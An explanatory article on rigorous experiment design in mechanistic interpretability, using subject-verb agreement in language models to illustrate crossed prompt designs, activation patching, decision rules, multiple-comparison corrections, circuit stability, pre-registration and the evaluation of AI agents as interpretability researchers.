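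The next experiment should be one for which the remaining mechanisms predict different results. Take the neuron from the XOR example, with activations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose one hypothesis is that it stores OR while AND is stored elsewhere, and the other is the reverse. The researcher patches in the value 0.5, taken from a run in which one input is 1:

| Run that receives the patch | Prediction if the neuron stores OR | Prediction if it stores AND |
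|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs are 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the network outputs 1 both times, both hypotheses are wrong. This result would fit a third mechanism, in which the neuron stores the number of inputs that are 1 and later layers check whether that number is exactly one.

Sometimes no available swap or input can distinguish the remaining mechanisms, as with the two sorting methods inside a single component. The researcher can then study the component in finer detail or leave the question open. Méloux and colleagues point out a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

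## How should the experiment be designed before it is run?

In "The key to the cabinets is missing", the verb agrees with the subject, "key", not the nearer noun, "cabinets". People sometimes say "are" instead, a mistake linguists call agreement attraction. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) uses the same example. Language models also do worse when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that the drop varies with the kind of sentence, which may mean that models rely partly on surface patterns instead of a general rule.

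A model's choice between "is" and "are" therefore has several possible explanations, and the following design separates them. Its numbers are illustrative, except where a named study reports them.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

Take a model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The hypothesis is that, by the end of layer 8, the residual stream at the last word before the verb contains the subject's number (singular or plural), and that later layers read it there to choose the verb. It has three rivals:

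- **Nearest noun:** the last word's activation stores the number of the closest noun, and the verb follows that.
- **Plural count:** it stores how many plural nouns the phrase contains.
- **Late transfer:** the subject's number is still at the subject's own position after layer 8, and a later attention head brings it to the last word.

The prompts combine singular and plural subjects with singular and plural nearest nouns, with all four combinations in equal proportions. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The last column is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

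| Prompt | Subject | Nearest noun | Plural nouns | Right verb | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | singular | singular | 0 | is | −3.0 |
| The key to the cabinets | singular | plural | 1 | is | −1.5 |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | 1 | are | 2.5 |
| The keys to the cabinets | plural | plural | 2 | are | 3.0 |

With only the top and bottom rows, all three variables would change together. Using all the rows separates their effects. Making the subject plural raises the logit difference by 5.5 if the nearest noun is singular and by 4.5 if it is plural, an average of 5.0. Making the nearest noun plural raises the logit difference by 1.5 if the subject is singular and by 0.5 if it is plural, an average of 1.0.

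Real models show a similar imbalance. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested every combination of the subject's number, the nearest noun's number and whether the verb was correct. After a singular subject, a plural noun in between lowered the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable. The effect was much smaller after plural subjects.

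### Training the probe

The researcher trains a logistic regression to predict the subject's number from the last word's activation after layer 8, using equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt. If the training data contained only the top and bottom rows, the probe could score 100% by detecting whether the last word is "cabinet" or "cabinets".

Prompts in which the two nouns always differ in number have the same flaw, because the probe can read the number of the nearest noun and reverse it. The test sentences in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) are an example, with up to three intervening nouns that all differ in number from the subject. They suit that paper's purpose of measuring how well models choose verbs, but a probing experiment needs every combination of singular and plural nouns.

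The test prompts should use nouns that never appeared in training, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising words. Some of the nouns should have irregular plurals, such as "men", so that "plural" doesn't always mean "ends in s". The researcher should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of prompt in which the nouns differ in number.

Even a perfect score on these prompts doesn't rule out the plural count. The last word shows whether the nearest noun is plural, so if the activation also stores the count, a linear probe can subtract:

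subject's number = number of plural nouns − nearest noun's number (plural = 1, singular = 0)

A third noun removes this shortcut. In "The keys to the cabinet near the door", subtracting the last noun from the count leaves the sum of the subject and the middle noun. When only one of these is plural, the sum is 1 whichever it is, so a probe that relies on the count would be at chance.

### Choosing the patches

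Each patch copies a whole activation from a source prompt into a run on a base prompt. Patches A, B and C replace the last word's activation after layer 8, while patch D replaces the subject's.

| Patch | Source | Base |
|---|---|---|
| A: subject changes | The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet |
| B: nearest noun changes | The key to the cabinets | The key to the cabinet |
| C: both change, in opposite directions | The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets |
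| D: as A, but at the subject's position | The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet |

The explanations then make different predictions:

| Measurement | Hypothesis | Nearest noun | Plural count | Late transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy when the nouns differ | high | near 0% | 50% | high |
| Probe's accuracy when the nouns differ | high | 50% | up to 100% | 50% |
| Patch A | towards "are" | no effect | towards "are" | no effect |
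| Patch B | little effect | towards "are" | towards "are" | little effect |
| Patch C | towards "are" | towards "is" | no effect | little effect |
| Patch D | no effect | no effect | no effect | towards "are" |

The top row needs no access to activations. A model that followed only the nearest noun would get nearly all of these prompts wrong, and one that followed only the count would give both kinds the same verb, so high accuracy rules out both as complete accounts of the verb choice. The patches are still necessary because the last word's activation could hold the nearest noun's number or the count after layer 8, and the subject's number could arrive later.

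Patch C is the most informative of the three at the last word, because the hypothesis and the nearest-noun account predict opposite shifts and the plural-count account predicts none. The plural-count account also predicts shifts of equal size for A and B, since both patches raise the count from 0 to 1.

The researcher should also run every patch in reverse, because noising and denoising can disagree and, for grammatical number, because the model may mark only one of the two values. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features for singular and plural in Pythia-70m. Changing the plural features switched the verb more effectively than changing the singular ones, and they report similar results in two larger models. They conclude that the model marks plurals and represents singular as the absence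 of a mark. If so, a search for a "singular" direction could fail even though the model tracks number.

### Setting the decision rule

To put the patches on one scale, the researcher divides each change in the logit difference by 5.0, the average effect of changing the subject. A score of 1 means the patch had as much effect as changing the subject in the text. The nearest noun also has an effect, up to 1.5 / 5.0 = 0.3 on this scale, so the rule can't require patch B to score 0.

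| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| No verdict | The model chooses the right verb in less than 90% of either kind of prompt in which the nouns differ, or a placebo patch scores above 0.1. |
| Supported | The probe reaches 90% on new nouns, including prompts with a third noun. The 95% confidence intervals for A and C lie above 0.6, and those for B and D lie between −0.4 and 0.4. |
| Refuted | The interval for A or C lies below 0.3. |
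| Undecided | Any other result. |

The placebo patch comes from a prompt with different nouns but the same grammatical numbers, such as "The label on the bottle" when the original prompt is "The key to the cabinet". If this patch changes the verb, patching at this site disturbs the model in some way unrelated to number.

A result can refute the hypothesis even if the probe is perfect, because the hypothesis is that the model uses the number stored at the last word. If A and D both score about 0.5, the subject's number may reach the verb by two routes. Patching both positions at once should then score about 1.

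The intervals should reflect the number of nouns as well as the number of prompts. Twenty subjects combined with twenty other nouns give 400 prompts, but if the model treats one subject oddly, that affects all 20 prompts containing it. The researcher can allow for this by resampling nouns instead of single prompts when computing the intervals.

This hypothesis would probably fail in at least one real model. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied such sentences in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers. In that model, the subject's number travels from the subject to the last word mainly through a single attention head in layer 13. Because this transfer happens late, after layer 8 patch A should have little effect and patch D should have a large one.

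The claim should also name the version of the model, because the mechanism can change during training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but it relied on two other heads at that stage, and its accuracy barely changed when the mechanism changed.

### Exploration and confirmation

Researchers usually choose a site, such as layer 8, after patching every layer and head on a few hundred prompts. Those prompts can't also confirm the claim, because the researchers picked the site for its high score on them.

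Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 144 scores will still average about 0.13, but the same head's score on fresh prompts will average 0.

The remedy is to search on one set of prompts, write down the claim and the decision rule, and then test the claim once on another set. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs of sentences to find candidate components and 192 different pairs to evaluate them. Testing on new sentences from the same template only reduces the risk that a result is due to chance in the original sample, so Yao and colleagues also tested the final circuit on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with no intervening noun, and text from Wikipedia.

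*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) developed its rule for counting a head as specialised by inspecting runs of a 760-million-parameter model, then fixed the rule before applying it to a billion-parameter model. It labels later checks of the rule as exploratory.

### False alarms from many tests

Searching many components also produces false alarms. If m tests have no real effect to find, the expected number of significant results at level α is m × α, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level, the expected number is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. Finer units produce more false alarms because there are more of them to test. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*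 (2026) tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons, which would give about 316 false alarms at the 5% level if none of the connections were real.

The usual corrections sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th with a stricter threshold. Suppose the six smallest of the 144 p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0016 and 0.004, and none of the other 138 passes any correction.

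| Correction | Threshold for place i | What it limits | Heads that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.05 / 144 | Chance of any false alarm | 2 |
| Holm | 0.05 / (145 − i), stopping at the first failure | Chance of any false alarm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × i / 144, up to the last p-value that passes | Expected share of false alarms among the heads that pass | 5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | The same, divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/144, or 5.55 | The same share, however the tests depend on each other | 1 |

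Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search whose results the researcher will retest, since a few false positives will do little harm. It assumes the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Heads in one model share prompts and inputs, so the video study calls this an assumption.

No correction for multiple comparisons removes effects that are real but tiny. In the video study, most heads passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only a small minority met a minimum effect size. The decision rule for the agreement experiment therefore uses effect size. The experiment also avoids most of the multiple-comparisons problem by testing four patches chosen in advance instead of 144 heads.

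A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 16 main tests, and 7 were significant before Holm's correction and 6 after it. The test that lost significance was a control that should have shown no effect, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove the effect is zero. For the same reason, the rule for patches B and D requires the whole interval to lie close to zero, not just include it.

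### Looking at the results early

Researchers often check a patching experiment after a few hundred prompts and stop if the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra look at the data makes a convincing result more likely to appear by chance.

Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, however often the researcher looks. In the simplest version, the total error allowance δ = 0.05 is spread over every possible sample size n:

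δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with a margin of √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The allowances add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The resulting interval is more than twice as wide as one for a fixed sample size, with a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 tests and 0.034 after 10,000.

A more complicated version gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little. After 2,000 tests on circuits for indirect object identification, its margin of error was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the simple version. It needed 102 tests to show that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875. Asiaee's method also lets the researcher test more of the prompts or patches that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so the average still describes the original mix.

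Clipping patch scores to the range 0 to 1, as Asiaee does, would be a mistake in the agreement experiment. It would change the negative score that the nearest-noun account predicts for patch C to 0, and it would give random scatter around 0 a positive average. The researcher can clip to the range −1 to 1 instead, which doubles the margin in the simple version. Asiaee stresses that the method measures a chosen score precisely but can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

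### How stable are discovered circuits?

If the exploratory stage produces a whole circuit instead of one head, the researcher should check whether slightly different data would have produced a different one. Méloux and colleagues did this in their study of interpretability as statistical estimation. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement (a bootstrap), searched for a circuit in each, and compared the results by the Jaccard index:

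Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits with 20 connections each that share 14 have a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.561 under resampling, so a typical pair of circuits shared roughly 70% of their connections. The average was 0.799 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, but it leaves out subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

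The search method's settings also affected which circuit it found. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some settings gave circuits that hardly overlapped with the most typical one, with an index of 0.086 for the Greater-Than task and 0.071 for indirect object identification. Even when a search returns similar circuits each time, they may not explain the behaviour. Circuits for the agreement task were the most stable, at 0.53 to 0.96, yet each of the seven, when run alone, gave a different answer from the full model on 73% to 76% of prompts.

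Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their searches used fast approximations to patching, which add their own errors, and the index weights trivial and vital connections equally. For a claim about one head, it is more useful to report how often that head appears, for example in 97 of 100 resamples.

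### Pre-registration in two studies

Pre-registration means fixing the claim and the decision rule, in a record that others can check, before seeing the data. Two papers from 2026 show how it works for language models and similar networks.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how small language models lose rules they have learned. One model correctly continued "Sue cried because" with "she" in 94% of test cases early in training, but in almost none later. Before reading the relevant data, the researchers saved every metric, threshold and prediction to a version-controlled repository. They dated any later changes and left some training runs unread for a future replication. They also wrote validity checks that could leave a prediction unscored, for example if editing the training text had damaged unrelated abilities.

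Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The researchers had also named 7 results that would count against a whole group of predictions, and 2 of them occurred.

The failures taught them several things:

- They predicted that adding supporting examples to the training text would restore the lost rule. It didn't, even at three times the density that sustains the rule elsewhere, though turning all the supporting examples into counterexamples destroyed the rule in every run. This asymmetry became one of the paper's main findings.
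- Both predictions about which rules would survive, based on a count of supporting examples, failed. The researchers then found that their counter had missed the girls' names in the web text entirely.
- They predicted that all models trained on web text would end below a certain accuracy. One ended above it, which refuted the universal claim but not the general trend.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds for explaining a small network that checks sequences of brackets. The network's behaviour missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74, and the paper reports this as a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. The other three tests passed, but they could hardly have failed, because the explanation consisted of the network's own weights with labels attached. Comparing the two sets of weights therefore gave a difference of exactly zero.

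The other two tests compared the predicted effects of changing components with the measured effects. The original plan was to make the predictions with attribution patching, but those predictions correlated poorly with the measurements, and negatively in three of five networks. The replacement method's predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. The paper acknowledges that passing these tests shows only that the calculation works.

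For four other networks trained on the task, the effects predicted by the same explanation correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99. That failure led to the paper's main finding, that the networks store similar information in coordinates rotated relative to each other.

A threshold fixed in advance is no use if the test can't fail. One safeguard is to run the test first on a case that should fail it. The bracket study built a decoy network by blurring one set of output weights, and the decoy's behavioural error was 977 times as large as the real network's. In the agreement experiment, the researcher could build a small network that follows the nearest noun and check that the decision rule rejects the hypothesis for that network.

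### Does this slow down exploratory work?

The strongest argument against strict plans is that a young field learns most by exploring. Lan and colleagues, who want common standards for auditing interpretability research, agree that free exploration has suited the field. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A researcher who has never seen how a model handles agreement has no reason to choose layer 8 or a threshold of 0.6, so a plan written at that point would mostly be guesses.

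Only the confirmatory stage needs a plan. Beforehand, researchers can patch anything in any order, as long as they report which results came from this search. After the search produces a claim, writing down four patches and a decision rule takes perhaps an afternoon, and generating fresh prompts takes almost no effort. Li and Sreedhar's much larger project needed about 36 hours of training on a single graphics processor. Their dated amendments also show that researchers can change a plan openly.

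A better objection is that registration proves less here than in medicine. Anyone can run a public model on the "fresh" prompts before registering a prediction, whereas a doctor can't see a trial's results before recruiting patients. Readers have to trust that the researcher didn't look first. For an important claim, having a second team test it with their own prompts gives better protection than registration.

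### AI agents as experimenters

Language models can now run much of this cycle themselves. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one such system, which ties each hypothesis to specific tests and records them. Two other studies from 2026 measured how well agents explain the components of circuits that researchers had already located.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of their 163 components is known. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, writes code to test the proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test refutes it. Different language models had different strengths:

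| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for the component, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Quality of the written description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% |

Always choosing the most common category would give the right answer 44% of the time. These agents usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations. Most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, faulty code or hypotheses they never resolved. On an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way, the Claude agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

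The known programs matter because comparison with published work can mislead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. Its explanations often matched the experts', but the researchers found four problems with taking this as success:

- **Memory:** when asked directly, the model could recite the circuit for indirect object identification, including the positions of the heads. It didn't mention this while analysing the circuit.
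- **Guessing:** for another task, it could guess a mechanism close to the published one without running any experiments.
- **Unreliable answers:** experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.
- **No credit for method:** a system that read a fixed set of results and answered once, with no experiments of its own, scored about as well as the agent.

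When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results given to the agent, its accuracy fell sharply, but only once the results were more than 70% noise, so memory alone didn't explain its accuracy.

They also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If an agent is right that two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For indirect object identification, groupings of heads that did well on this test tended to agree with the experts' groupings. In Pythia-160M, there was almost no such relationship. The test checks which heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

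Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today. The memory problem is likely to get worse, because newer models have been trained on more published circuits. Agents also make multiple testing a more pressing problem. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls, and if even 1,000 of them had been significance tests at the 5% level, about 50 could have been false alarms. An agent should therefore log every test it runs, and the final test should use prompts the agent has never seen.

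### A checklist

1. State the claim with its model version, site, target variable, prompts and metric, and list the assumptions that link the metric to the mechanism.
2. Write down the rivals and what each predicts for every measurement. If two predict the same results throughout, add a prompt or a patch that separates them.
3. Cross the target variable with each nuisance variable, in equal numbers, and check that the model performs the task on every combination.
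4. Split the prompts by noun, name or topic before searching, and keep one part unseen.
5. Include a placebo patch, patch in both directions, and measure the whole-state effect if the claim concerns a learned direction.
6. Fix the thresholds for support and refutation, and run the rule on a decoy that should fail.
7. Record the number of components and settings tried, correct for them, and report how often the result survives resampling.
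8. Decide the sample size in advance or use intervals that allow repeated looks.
9. Register the plan, run the confirmatory test once, and publish the failed and unscoreable predictions with the rest.
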